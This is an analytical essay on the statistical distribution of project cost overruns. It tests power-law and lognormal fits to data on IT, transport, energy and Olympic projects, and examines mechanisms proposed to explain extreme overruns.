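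None of these samples contains a ratio near 280, but samples of this size would be unlikely to. At an exponent of 1.3, the maximum in a sample of 4,677 projects should typically be about 25 times the maximum in a sample of 72. Multiplying the highest ratio that Jenkins and colleagues found by 25 gives roughly 155, within a factor of two of the actual maximum. This check is rough because single maxima vary so much, but it shows that the small samples are consistent with the large one.

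Estimates vary more for ordinary IT projects. The US Department of Defense reported that 35 percent of its IT projects were within budget in the 2020 fiscal year, compared with 59 percent of those in the Oxford database. Differences in the kind of project, or in what counts as the budget, could explain the gap.

### Roads and railways

The best independent data on transport projects come from the Grattan Institute, an Australian policy research organization. Its researchers linked quarterly releases of the Investment Monitor, in which the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics has tracked planned public and private investments since 2001. This let them follow each project's published cost from first announcement to completion. Because the Monitor records projects as owners announce them, it does not depend on which owners later agree to share their accounts.

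In *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Terrill, Coates and Danks (2016) describe an early version of the dataset, with 542 completed road and rail projects and 294 that were never completed. To test the data, they collected their own figures for 51 of the larger projects and found similar total costs at each stage.

*The rise of megaprojects* (Terrill, Emslie and Moran, 2020) covers every Australian public road and rail project worth at least A$20 million completed between early 2001 and early 2020. Together, the projects cost 21 percent more than governments had first announced. Only a third overran, and the 14 percent of projects that overran by more than half accounted for 82 percent of total overruns, or A$31 billion of A$38 billion.

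The share of projects above 1.5 is close to what one would expect from the Oxford data. About 78 percent of the projects in the 2016 version were roads, and with that mix, the Oxford shares of 10 percent for roads and 27 percent for rail average just under 14 percent. The agreement is partly a coincidence, though, because the Australian figures measure overruns from the first announcement, which usually makes them larger.

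The two sources differ much more on small overruns. On the Oxford figures, about 60 percent of projects in such a mixture would go over budget, nearly twice the Australian share. The Investment Monitor relies on budgets, announcements and news reports, so it may miss some small revisions.

The Australian data also show that a few projects can dominate a portfolio's total losses because of their size, even if its cost ratios have a thin tail. Seven of the largest projects accounted for more than a third of the net overrun. The worst of them, Brisbane's Clem Jones Tunnel, cost A$4.2 billion against an original figure of about A$1.1 billion, a ratio of 3.8, which added A$3.1 billion to the total because the project was so large.

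The average overrun depends considerably on the starting point used to measure it. Governments announced a third of the projects before formally committing to them, and these overran by 35 percent on average, compared with 13 percent for the rest. About half of the 35 percent increase came before the commitment. Measured from the commitment, these projects overran by 16 percent on average, close to the figure for the rest. The Oxford averages for roads and rail, weighted in the Australian proportions, come to about 20 percent.

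Sydney Metro Northwest was over or under budget depending on which estimate is used as the baseline. The government first announced a cost of A$6.7 billion in 2010, and a later government raised the estimate to A$8.3 billion in its 2013 budget. The line opened in 2019 at a cost of A$7.3 billion, 9 percent above the first figure and 12 percent below the second.

Several other national studies also found lower average cost overruns than the Oxford group did. In their 2016 paper, Terrill and colleagues compare these studies with Flyvbjerg's figures for 1,603 road and rail projects in 20 countries.

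| Sample | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| 20 countries, roads | 24% |
| 20 countries, rail | 40% |
| Netherlands, transport projects | 16.5% |
| Sweden, roads | 5.5% |
| Canada, roads | 5% |
| Canada, rail | 14% |
| Australia, survey of 58 road and rail projects | 12% |

The Dutch study is the most informative of these because its researchers extended the Dutch part of Flyvbjerg's own sample and used the same method. Its lower average therefore probably reflects differences between countries or in the choice of projects. Terrill and colleagues conclude that overruns depend partly on national institutions and that governments could largely prevent them. The differences between the studies' results are consistent with that view but do not establish it, because the studies also cover different periods and kinds of project. The differences do show that an agency should prefer data from its own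 country when it has enough.

### Energy projects

The main comparison of energy projects is by Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues at Boston University. According to Hurley's summary for the university, it covers 662 projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. More than 60 percent went over budget, and the average construction overrun was 40 percent.

Their ranking of technologies is similar to the Oxford one. Nuclear plants did worst, with an average overrun of 102.5 percent, compared with 120 percent in the Oxford data. Solar and electricity transmission projects did best, often finishing early or below the expected cost, and wind farms also did well. The two teams may have used some of the same public records, so their findings are not fully independent, but the similarity makes it less likely that the ranking depends on how the Oxford group selected and classified its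 projects.

The Boston study also covers hydrogen plants and carbon capture and storage, which are not on the Oxford list. Both had significant average overruns, but few such projects exist so far, and later ones may differ.

The average overrun appears to be much higher when projects are weighted by budget. CFO Brew (2025) gives the combined budget of the 662 projects as $812 billion, while Hurley describes them as $1.358 trillion of investment. If the second figure is their final cost, the projects together cost 67 percent more than planned, compared with an average overrun of 40 percent for individual projects, so larger projects must have had higher percentage overruns than smaller ones. This fits the team's finding that the risk of cost escalation was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts, roughly the size of a large nuclear plant. A government that used the 40 percent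 average to set a reserve for its whole energy program could therefore set aside too little, even if no single project had an extreme overrun.

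## Whether the data establish infinite variance

A fitting routine returns a tail exponent for any list of numbers, whether or not they follow a power law, so the exponent of 1.3 for IT costs does not by itself show that their variance is infinite. The strength of the evidence for infinite variance also depends on how well a power law fits the largest overruns, and on whether a distribution with finite variance fits them equally well.

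### How to fit a power law

The Oxford researchers follow a procedure set out by Clauset and colleagues. It starts with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose n projects have cost ratios x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, all above a known cut-off m. If they follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

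n ln α + nα ln m − (α + 1) Σ ln x<sub>i</sub>

This is largest where its derivative with respect to α is zero, which gives

α = n / Σ ln(x<sub>i</sub>/m)

The estimate is thus one divided by the average logarithm of x/m, and its standard error is about α/√n. For example, five projects with ratios of 2.2, 2.6, 3, 5 and 20 and a cut-off of 2.0 give an exponent of 1.26, with a standard error of 0.56. If the largest ratio were 40, the exponent would fall only to 1.07, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values. When Clauset and colleagues applied the formula to 10,000 random numbers with a true exponent of 1.5, they got 1.50, which was far closer than the estimate from fitting a straight line to a histogram.

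The analyst next chooses the cut-off. If it is too low, the fit includes ordinary projects that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit leaves out useful data. The usual solution is to try every possible cut-off and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the data. Repeating the whole procedure on thousands of bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the original data, shows how uncertain the cut-off and the exponent are.

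The analyst then tests the fit by generating artificial data sets from the fitted curve. The p-value is the share of these data sets that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues consider a power law plausible if this share is above 0.1. But a small sample can pass the test because it is too small to reveal a bad fit, so the analyst finally compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. Vuong's test checks whether one distribution makes the data significantly more probable than another.

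In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues got these results for IT costs (the exponents are tail exponents):

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Exponent with a cut-off of 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Best cut-off | 2.0 |
| Exponent above 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Cut-off in 5,000 bootstrap samples | mean 2.05, standard deviation 1.22 |
| Exponent in the same samples | mean 1.35, standard deviation 0.20 |
| p-value for the fit, from two tests | 0.18 and 0.27 |

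The paper also gives a standard error of 0.058 for the exponent, which assumes that the cut-off is known. The bootstrap figure of 0.20 is more than three times as large because it includes the uncertainty about the cut-off. Even so, the mean estimate is more than three standard deviations below 2, the threshold for infinite variance. If the tail really is a power law that starts near a ratio of 2.0, the evidence for infinite variance is strong.

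### The lognormal as a rival

Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected the lognormal distribution for IT costs because its best fit, with a cut-off of 10, failed the goodness-of-fit tests (p = 0.02 and 0.03), and because Vuong's test strongly favored the power law for all ratios above 1.0 (p < 0.001).

The second result does not support infinite variance, because the power law in that comparison had an exponent of 2.2, which gives a finite variance. The true exponent for that range may be slightly lower. A power law starting at 1.0 would need an exponent of 1.9 to match the numbers of projects above 1.0 and 2.0 in the 2023 clarification by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. That is close to 2, the border between finite and infinite variance.

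There is also a mathematical reason to doubt both results. Above a fixed cut-off, the lognormal density is proportional to

x<sup>−1+μ/σ²</sup> × e<sup>−(ln x)²/2σ²</sup>

If μ falls and σ rises so that −μ/σ<sup>2</sup> stays equal to α, the second factor approaches 1 and the curve becomes a power law with exponent α. The best lognormal above a given cut-off can therefore never fit noticeably worse than the best power law, so the lognormal that fit worse in the comparison cannot have been the best one. Its published parameters, μ = 0.56 and σ = 0.72, imply that at least 43 percent of over-budget projects would exceed a ratio of 2.0, but 26.5 percent did.

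The bootstrap results support the same conclusion. When the researchers refitted the lognormal to resampled data, μ averaged −11.95 with a standard deviation of 17.18, and σ averaged 3.42. A lognormal with μ and σ at these averages is almost a power law over the range of the data.

The IT data rule out a single lognormal for all projects. A lognormal that matches the observed median of 1.0 and the 10.6 percent of projects above 2.0 would have a σ of about 0.56. It would give a ratio above 10 about once in 60,000 projects, compared with about once in 77 under the fitted power law. The large overruns alone could still follow a lognormal tail.

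For example, a lognormal with μ = −1.37 and σ = 1.65 matches the fitted power law at ratios of 2.0 and 10. The two largest IT ratios, about 240 and 280, are evidence against this lognormal, which would produce two ratios that high in only about 0.3 percent of samples of 4,677, compared with 26 percent for the power law. A wider lognormal would fit these ratios better, but its variance would be even larger, though still finite.

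For the Olympic Games, Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not determine whether a power law or a lognormal distribution fits better. Vuong's test gave a p-value of 0.085 for all 19 Games and 0.80 for those with a ratio above about 1.5. The researchers write that the first result leans toward the power law, but under their published parameters the data are about 1.7 times as probable with the lognormal as with the simple Pareto curve. Neither difference is large enough to decide between the distributions.

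The expected cost of the Games depends heavily on the choice of distribution. The lognormal has a mean cost ratio of 2.7, almost the same as the sample average, while the highest published power-law estimate of the mean is 8.5. Montreal's ratio of 8.2 is not enough to choose between the two distributions, because the chance of at least one ratio that high among 19 Games is about 16 percent under the lognormal and 80 percent under the simple Pareto.

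### Where the tail begins

The exponent of a true power law should stay the same, apart from chance, as the cut-off rises. For a lognormal it should increase, because the curve keeps getting steeper. The exponent for IT projects instead tends to fall, and is below 1 for cut-offs between 7.1 and 18.8. This is evidence against a simple lognormal, but also means that no single power law describes all the overruns.

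Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude from the exponents below 1 that the average IT overrun "does not exist". Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Under the fitted curve, about 95 projects have ratios above 7.1 and about 27 have ratios above 18.8. The actual numbers are probably somewhat higher, since they report that ratios above 10 are more common than the curve predicts. With so few projects, the standard error of the exponent is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so an exponent slightly below 1 is hard to distinguish from one slightly above it. Only the far tail determines whether a mean exists, and for cut-offs above 18.8 their estimated exponent is no longer below 1.

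*Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a 2024 review, repeats the claim, citing the IT study for exponents of 1 or less in part of the tail. It lists IT overruns alongside the sizes of frauds detected in firms, for which another team estimated an exponent of 0.65.

The cut-off matters even more for the 2026 comparison of project types, in which Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an exponent of 0.97 for all projects except solar, wind, transmission and pipelines. They do not state the cut-off for this figure and refer readers to their separate article on IT. They define the upper tail both as ratios above 1.0 and as ratios above 1.5, but the exponent does not fit either definition.

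Of the 11,011 projects in the full sample, 5,596 (51 percent) had ratios above 1.0 and about 18 percent had ratios above 1.5. For a power law that starts at 1.0, these shares imply an exponent of about 2.5. With an exponent of 0.97, about 34 percent of projects would have ratios above 1.5, almost twice the actual share.

A power law with a cut-off of 1.5 does not fit either. About 1,940 of the projects outside the four modular types had ratios above 1.5. If these followed a power law with an exponent of 0.97, their average ratio would typically be 13 or more. But the average for the whole group, including projects below 1.5, is only 1.54. Even if every project below 1.5 had cost nothing, those above it could average no more than 8.2, and a realistic figure is about 4.

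The exponent of 0.97 therefore probably describes a small group of projects much further into the tail, as in the IT study. It would not mean that an ordinary 60 percent overrun on a dam or a railway belongs to an infinite-mean distribution. The exponent of 2.5 implied by the counts does not establish that the variance is finite, because it depends only on how many projects exceeded 1.0 and 1.5 and provides no information about the extremes.

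The contrast with the four modular types, whose exponent is 2.63, is also less clear than it looks. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a significant difference between the two exponents (p = 0.0046), but they used Mood's median test, which compares medians rather than tails. If the two fits start at different cut-offs, the exponents also describe different parts of their distributions.

### Small budgets

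A ratio can have a fat tail just because its denominator is sometimes close to zero. If actual costs were independent of the estimates, and estimates near zero were reasonably common, the ratio would have a tail exponent of 1 however predictable the costs were. The largest IT ratio, from the job estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000, looks like an extreme case. The customer might have ordered something entirely different, and an overrun of that size would not threaten many organizations.

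This one job noticeably affects the choice of distribution. Without it, the sample would contain one ratio of about 240 instead of two at least that high. A lognormal with σ = 1.65 has about a 7 percent chance of producing at least one ratio that high, so the lognormal would no longer be clearly implausible.

If small denominators caused the fat tail, it should be much thinner among the largest projects. But when Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the projects into three equal groups by estimated cost, they found no significant difference between the groups' tails (p = 0.863).

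This is good evidence that small projects do not account for the whole tail, but the test could have missed moderate differences between size groups. If the 495 projects with ratios above 2.0 are spread evenly, each of the three groups has about 165, and each exponent has a standard error of about 0.1. Two exponents would have to differ by almost 0.3 for the difference to be significant. If the exponent for the largest projects were 1.6, their variance would still be infinite, but those that passed 2.0 would have a 7.6 percent chance of exceeding 10, compared with 12.3 percent at an exponent of 1.3.

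The largest third also includes many projects that probably had budgets of only a few million dollars, because most projects in the sample were small. Some expensive projects did have extreme ratios of cost to estimate. One human resources system cost $659 million, and no estimate for that type of project exceeded $44.3 million. If its estimate is in the data, its ratio was at least about 15. One public-sector project cost $4.4 billion, and the highest public estimate was $594 million, so its ratio was at least 7. These cases are too few to measure an exponent for projects budgeted at $100 million or more.

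### Mixed populations

Mixing normal distributions with the same mean but different variances can produce data that look like a power law. IT projects could be such a mixture if small projects or certain types of system are much less predictable than others.

A mixture of only a few normal distributions would not easily explain the largest ratios. Suppose 90% of projects have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the other 10% have a standard deviation of 200, with an average ratio of 1.0 in both groups. A ratio above 10 would then occur about once in three million projects.

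Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested several possible causes of a mixture and found no significant differences. They compared projects by size, source, duration and type (p > 0.092 for type), and compared the 593 projects from organizations that contributed only one with the 4,084 from organizations that contributed several (p = 0.492). They report that the fat tails in the larger database did not depend on the projects' source, size, duration, year or classification.

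These tests make the mixtures that the researchers could observe less likely explanations. They cannot rule out a mixture based on something the records omit, such as whether an IT project was agile (planned and delivered in short stages) or followed a fixed plan. Also, most of the p-values come from Vuong's test, which normally compares two distributions fitted to the same data, not one distribution fitted to two groups.

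A mixture can also have a true power-law tail. If each project's variance is drawn from a suitable distribution, the mixture is exactly a Student t distribution, which has infinite variance when its tail exponent is 2 or less. A planner who can identify the risky group in advance should forecast each group separately. Otherwise, the planner faces the mixture's fat tail, whatever its origin.

### Limits on what a project can cost

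Since no project can cost more money than exists, the true mean and variance of project costs are finite even when those of the fitted curve are not. The same is true of deaths in armed conflicts, which Cirillo and Taleb studied, since no war can kill more people than are alive. The death tolls of the largest wars in their data were so far below this limit that the fitted curve still had an infinite mean.

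Their solution is to transform the data before fitting the curve. If L is the lowest value in the tail and H is the upper limit, they replace each value y with

φ(y) = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

When L and y are both far below H, φ(y) is almost equal to y, so the transformation hardly changes the data. As y approaches H, φ(y) goes to infinity. The analyst can therefore fit an ordinary power law to the transformed values, even one with an infinite mean, and then convert it back into a distribution whose values never exceed H. The mean of this distribution, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean, is always finite.

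Suppose cost ratios above 2.0 have an exponent of 0.97. The method then gives an average ratio for these projects of about 9 with an upper limit of 100, about 14 with a limit of 1,000, and about 20 with a limit of 10,000. Raising the limit a hundredfold only roughly doubles the average, so a planner with a rough idea of the limit can still get a usable figure.

The real limit may be well below an owner's total resources, because owners cancel projects that become too expensive. The tail might then follow a power law at first and fall much faster beyond some point. Clauset and colleagues include a power law with an exponential cut-off among the distributions that analysts may want to consider. This distribution has a finite variance whatever its exponent. The IT study formally compared the power law only with the lognormal. Data with a largest ratio of 280 also cannot show the shape of the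 tail at 1,000.

### Baselines and access to the data

In 2018 Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui harshly criticized the Oxford group's work on transport projects, calling some of its findings "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring cost overruns against the estimate at the decision to build could exaggerate them. They preferred the budget at the time of contracting, which is usually higher. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, while measuring against the earlier estimate shows whether decision makers had accurate information. The earlier estimate makes sense as the baseline for an owner deciding whether to build.

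The baseline has less effect on the tail exponent than on the average overrun. If every budget rose by 20 percent between the decision and the contract, switching to the later baseline would divide every cost ratio by 1.2. With an exponent of 1.3, about 21 percent fewer projects would exceed any given ratio in the tail, but the exponent would not change. A later baseline would make the tail thinner only if the worst projects had unusually large budget increases before the contract.

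Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also criticized the original sample of 258 transport projects as unrepresentative and said it should have contained 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had themselves pointed out in 2002 that the sample was unrepresentative, and that the true overruns were probably higher because well-managed projects were more likely to have good data. They were also right that the size of the population hardly affects how large a sample needs to be. The figure of 383 seems to come from a standard formula for the sample size needed to estimate a percentage to within five points, and reaching that size does not make a sample representative.

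But Flyvbjerg and colleagues went too far in writing that "any sample size will do when significance has been shown". A small sample can show that the average overrun is above zero but provide little information about the tail. If 10 percent of 258 projects are in the tail, the standard error of the estimated tail exponent is about 20 percent of its value. Significance also does not correct for bias in how the researchers obtained the projects.

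The criticism that matters most for infinite variance is that other researchers lack access to the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted the data made public so that others could check the results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed in principle but said that many sources insist on non-disclosure agreements. Independent researchers therefore cannot refit the lognormal, try other cut-offs or remove the smallest projects. They may be able to obtain some of the data, since 2,653 of the IT projects came from US agencies through freedom of information requests, which others could repeat. In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues call for other researchers to replicate their results with new data.

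### What changes if the tail is lognormal

The table compares the power law for IT costs with the lognormal that matches it at ratios of 2.0 and 10.

| | Power law, α = 1.3 | Lognormal, σ = 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| P95 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| P99 | 12 | 12 |
| Ratio that one project in 1,000 exceeds | 72 | 42 |
| Chance of a ratio above 1,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Average ratio among projects above 2.0 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
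| Standard deviation among projects above 2.0 | infinite | 10 |
| Average size of the next record above 280 | 1,200 | 430 |

Budgets based on percentiles up to about the P99 would hardly change. The normal distribution would remain a bad model, and planners should still expect a few projects to account for much of the total overrun.

With this lognormal tail, the standard deviation would be finite but still of little use, because an agency would need almost seven million projects to estimate the variance to within about 10 percent. The average would be more useful than under the power law. With a true mean of roughly 1.5, its standard error would be about 0.05 for a sample of 4,677 projects, but about 0.5 for an agency with 50. Small agencies should therefore be wary of their own averages under either tail, while a large pooled database would give a reliable average if the tail is lognormal.

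The choice of distribution matters most in the far tail, where it strongly affects estimates of the worst possible loss and of how far the next record will exceed the last. An owner who would survive a cost of 40 times the estimate but not 70 times can't rely on the existing data to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

For the Olympics, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a city should bid only if it can accept a 20 percent risk of the Games costing at least three times the estimate. Their published parameters imply a higher risk, about 32 percent with the lognormal distribution and 27 percent with the simple Pareto. The two distributions differ much more on the chance of a tenfold increase, which is 0.3 percent with the lognormal and 6 percent with the Pareto. Under either distribution, a city that could not afford three times its estimate should not bid.

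## Why some projects have extreme overruns

Under the power law fitted to IT costs, about 41 percent of the projects that reach any given ratio of actual to estimated cost in the tail go on to at least double it. This share is the same at a ratio of 3 as at a ratio of 30. A good explanation must therefore show both why projects go over budget and why a project that already costs many times its estimate is still so likely to end up costing far more.

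### Adding, multiplying and dividing

Suppose a project has ten parts of equal planned cost, and each part is equally likely to cost 20 percent less or 25 percent more than planned. If the parts are independent, their errors largely cancel out when added. The project cannot cost more than 1.25 times its estimate.

If each of the same ten errors instead changes the cost of the whole project, for example by changing its scope, the errors multiply. The median cost ratio is still 1.0, but 17 percent of projects cost more than twice their estimates, 1 percent cost more than five times, and the worst has a ratio of 9.3.

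Multiplying many independent factors leads to a lognormal distribution, which has a finite variance. A power law requires a different mechanism, such as compound growth that stops at random, which is one of several that Newman reviews. For example, the cost of a troubled project might grow by 50 percent at each stage, with a 60 percent chance that the trouble continues to the next. The tail exponent is then ln(1/0.6)/ln(1.5), or about 1.26, and the variance is infinite. If the chance of continuing were 40 percent, the exponent would be about 2.26 and the variance would be finite. The risk of an extreme overrun can therefore depend as much on how readily owners stop or rescue a failing project as on how fast its costs grow.

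In *Double Whammy* (2013), Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest that scope creep compounds, because a larger project attracts more change requests. They also propose a forecasting rule that does not follow from compound growth. If a project is 20 percent over budget at the halfway point, they raise 20 to the power of 2.1 and forecast a final overrun of 540 percent. Steady compound growth would give 44 percent. The same rule gives about 3 percent if 20 percent is written as 0.2.

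Dividing by a number close to zero can also create a fat tail, as may happen when overruns are calculated as a percentage of tiny budgets. The same could happen to the cost of finishing a project if a team is still paid while its progress nearly stops. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite a similar result by Barseghyan, who combined thin-tailed distributions of developers' productivity and task difficulty and got a fat-tailed distribution of durations.

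Several mechanisms can produce the same kind of tail, so a tail's shape does not show what caused it. *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, concludes that power laws arise from a number of different mechanisms and that a unified theory probably does not exist.

### The forest-fire model

For IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that a problem in one component spreads to others. They base this idea on the forest-fire model from physics, in which the forest is a square grid and each square either contains trees or is empty. Lightning strikes a random square, and the fire spreads to neighboring squares with trees until it has burned the whole connected cluster. Identical lightning strikes can therefore cause very different amounts of damage, depending on the size of the cluster they hit.

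Whether the fires follow a power law depends on how full the grid is. Newman explains this with a simpler model that fills squares at random. When 30 percent of squares are full, nearly all clusters are small, and at 90 percent almost all the filled squares belong to one huge cluster. Cluster sizes follow a power law only at a critical point of about 59.3 percent. A forest would be unlikely to have exactly this density by chance.

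The forest-fire model avoids this problem because trees keep growing between fires. A sparse forest fills up, while a dense one soon loses many of its trees to a large fire. The forest therefore moves by itself toward a state in which fires vary widely in size. Physicists call this self-organized criticality.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that IT systems resemble such forests because some links between components form unplanned as developers respond to changing requirements. The formation of these links is a plausible counterpart to tree growth, but the analogy has no counterpart to burning, since an overrun does not normally remove links. Without such removal, nothing obvious keeps an IT system near a critical point.

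### A simulated IT project

To test the idea, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a project with 300 components, close to the 273 applications that an earlier researcher had counted in the investment banking division of a European bank. Each component has a planned cost of one unit. In the model, 148 components have no links to others, 150 have between one and five, one has 25 and one has 75. The two hubs reflect earlier findings that a few components in real systems have far more links than the rest.

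In each run, the computer connects the components at random and chooses one to go over budget by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every value equally likely. All components linked to it then go over budget by the same amount, as do the components linked to those, and so on. The project's cost ratio is its total cost divided by 300. Across 5,000 runs, the ratios above 28.7 fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the real projects.

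The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.07, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues take as consistent with a power law but which is below the 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues require. The exponent is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.0 across resamples of the simulated data.

A more basic problem is that the extreme overruns the simulation is meant to explain are built into its assumptions. Every affected component ends up with the same cost ratio as the component that failed first, and the rest stay at 1.0. The project's ratio is the average over all components, so it can never exceed that of the first component to fail. A project can reach a ratio near 280 only because the researchers let a single component reach it, a limit they took from the largest overrun in their data. The spread of ratios does partly come from the links,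 since the researchers chose a distribution without a fat tail for the first overrun, but the simulation does not explain why any component should cost 280 times its estimate.

The simulated projects also perform far worse than real ones. In the resamples, an average of 881 of the 5,000 runs (about 18 percent) fell in the tail, which began at an average ratio of about 30. Under the curve fitted to the real data, only about one project in 300 exceeds a ratio of 28.7. Every simulated project went over budget, compared with 40 percent of the real ones.

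Extreme overruns are dozens of times more common in the simulation by Flyvbjerg and colleagues than in the real data. The simulated managers never intervene, and because the results are otherwise comparable to the real data, they infer that intervention may do little to contain overruns. The exponents are indeed comparable, but the difference in frequency is large enough that effective management could be preventing many extreme overruns.

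The results also depend on the assumption that an overrun spreads at full size, which the researchers had no theory or data to support. The components have 450 links, an average of 1.5 each. If each link passed on only half of an overrun, each step would add about 75% as much as the one before, and the expected total would be about four times the first overrun. At full size, each step adds more than the one before until the cascade runs out of new components.

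The simulation shows that cascades can produce a wide range of overruns, but not that they cause the overruns in real projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism "was not empirically tested".

### Cascades in real schedules

Construction and engineering schedules provide better evidence that problems spread, though for delays rather than costs. *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides, 2020) compared the planned and actual durations of activities in 14 projects. Deviations from plan clustered, and the size of one activity's deviation was correlated with the sizes of deviations up to four activities downstream. Projects with larger clusters had a higher share of late activities, even after adjusting for the total number of deviations.

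These correlations do not prove that one delay caused the next. Santolini and colleagues measured how long each activity took, not when it started, so waiting for an earlier activity to finish would not count as a deviation. Neighboring activities may have overrun because they shared a contractor, a site or bad weather.

In *Activity networks determine project performance*, Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022) looked at 77 construction projects for a critical point above which delays can spread in large cascades. In theory, a project passes this point when the chance that a link passes on a delay exceeds one divided by the average number of links per activity. Less than 1 percent of activities had delays larger than their slack (the time an activity can slip without delaying the whole project) below the critical point, compared with as much as 15 percent above it. This difference is partly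 a result of how the chance of transmission is measured, because large delays relative to slack raise both that measure and the share of affected activities.

The same threshold helps explain the IT simulation. With 1.5 links per component, large cascades become possible once the chance of transmission exceeds two-thirds. In the simulation it is 100 percent, so the simulated project is well past the critical point, at which cluster sizes would follow a power law. If the links point to random components, about one run in five should affect more than half of the project.

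Managers traditionally watch the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities, because any delay on it postpones the end date. Vazquez and colleagues found that when a schedule has ten times as many activities, the critical path's share of them is about one-sixth as large. They conclude that delay risk lies in the whole network, and *Local network growth* (2026) repeats this view.

Delays and costs accumulate differently. If two parallel activities each finish a month late, the project may be only one month late, but the owner pays for both overruns. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) shows that when single delays have sufficiently heavy tails, the largest contribution approximately determines the total delay. A network can thus pass on one extreme delay without making it larger. This may be one reason the fitted tail for IT schedules is thinner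 than the tail for IT costs.

### Long activities

The planned durations of a project's activities can have a fat tail even before anything goes wrong. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, examined 118 construction schedules with at least 1,000 activities each. Planned durations above ten days followed power laws, with a typical tail exponent of about 1.5. Most activities are short, but a few are extremely long.

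Vazquez attributes the fat tail in activity durations to specialization. Planners start with a few broad activities and repeatedly split them, as when "building the foundations" becomes excavating and pouring concrete. His model picks an activity at random, whatever its length, and replaces it with two that are half as long. Some activities happen not to be split, so they stay long. With a million activities, the model gives a tail exponent of 1.3, near the typical value in real schedules.

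These long activities matter because the model assumes that longer activities tend to have larger delays. When Vazquez replaced the planned durations with thin-tailed ones that had the same average, the predicted project delays became shorter. Setting all slack to zero made almost no difference.

However, the model's predicted delays are far too long. It gives two example projects a 95 percent chance of finishing at least about 42 and 13 years late, respectively, and the equivalent figure for most projects is around ten years. By comparison, road projects in the Oxford data took about five and a half years and overran their schedules by 38 percent on average. The model may still be right that long activities contribute more to delays, but its estimates are unsuitable for planning.

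Vazquez also derives a general formula for project delay. If the delays of single activities are lognormal, the formula gives the project's delay a power-law tail with an exponent of 1, and so an infinite mean. This cannot be right far into the tail. In his model, a project can be late by more than a given time only if at least one activity is late by more than that time. The probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities for each activity, and for a finite number of lognormal delays that sum falls faster than any power law.

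### Six features of the Olympic Games

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose six reasons for the extreme overruns of the Olympics. The first three concern the host's obligations. A host can rarely withdraw, and Denver is the only city to have withdrawn after winning the Games. The opening date is fixed, so the host cannot save money by taking longer. The host must also guarantee to cover any overrun. The International Olympic Committee sets many of the requirements and earns revenue from the Games, but does not bear that risk.

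The fourth reason is that the sports program and the technical standards leave little room for savings elsewhere. The fifth is the long planning period of seven to eleven years, in which recessions, price jumps or terrorist attacks can change the cost. The sixth is inexperience, because the Games usually move to a city that has never hosted them or has not done so for decades.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that all six increase convexity, which means that costs rise more than in proportion to a shock. For example, if one extra venue costs $100 million, two might cost $300 million because contractors are already busy. Convexity lengthens the upper tail, but it does not always produce a power law. Squaring a normally distributed shock is convex, yet the result has a finite variance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite the tail exponents below 2 as evidence of strong convexity, which is circular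 because convexity is supposed to explain those exponents.

The six features are hard to test because nearly all Games share them. They may explain why every Games went over budget, but they do not by themselves explain why the overrun was 2 percent in Beijing in 2008 and 720 percent in Montreal. They could explain that difference only if they amplified shocks that differed between cities.

Among the possible causes of a fat tail, irreversibility has the strongest theoretical support. In the compound growth example, raising the chance of continuing from 40 to 60 percent made the variance infinite. In the opposite case, Victoria cancelled the 2026 Commonwealth Games before the cost ratio could rise further.

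The other features have less support as causes of the tail:

- **Planning period.** If costs drift at random in percentage terms, the spread of their logarithms grows with the square root of time. Planning for eleven years instead of seven would increase it by about 25 percent. This widens a lognormal distribution but does not turn it into a power law. For IT, *Overspend?* and the 2022 study disagree on whether longer projects have larger overruns.
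- **Tight budgets.** Games with lower bids per athlete or per event tended to have higher percentage overruns, but the relationship was not statistically significant.
- **Inexperience.** Only Innsbruck has hosted twice within 20 years. It already had many of the venues in 1976, yet those Games cost more than five times as much as its 1964 Games after inflation. Innsbruck had taken over from Denver at short notice, so this is a poor test of experience.

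The guarantee may also encourage escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep funding a failing project because of what has already been spent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to preferential attachment, in which those who already have the most receive the most. Newman describes the standard model, the Yule process. In a version for projects, each project would start with one unit of money and receive further units in proportion to what it already has. If projects receive m further units on average, the tail exponent is 1 + 1/m.

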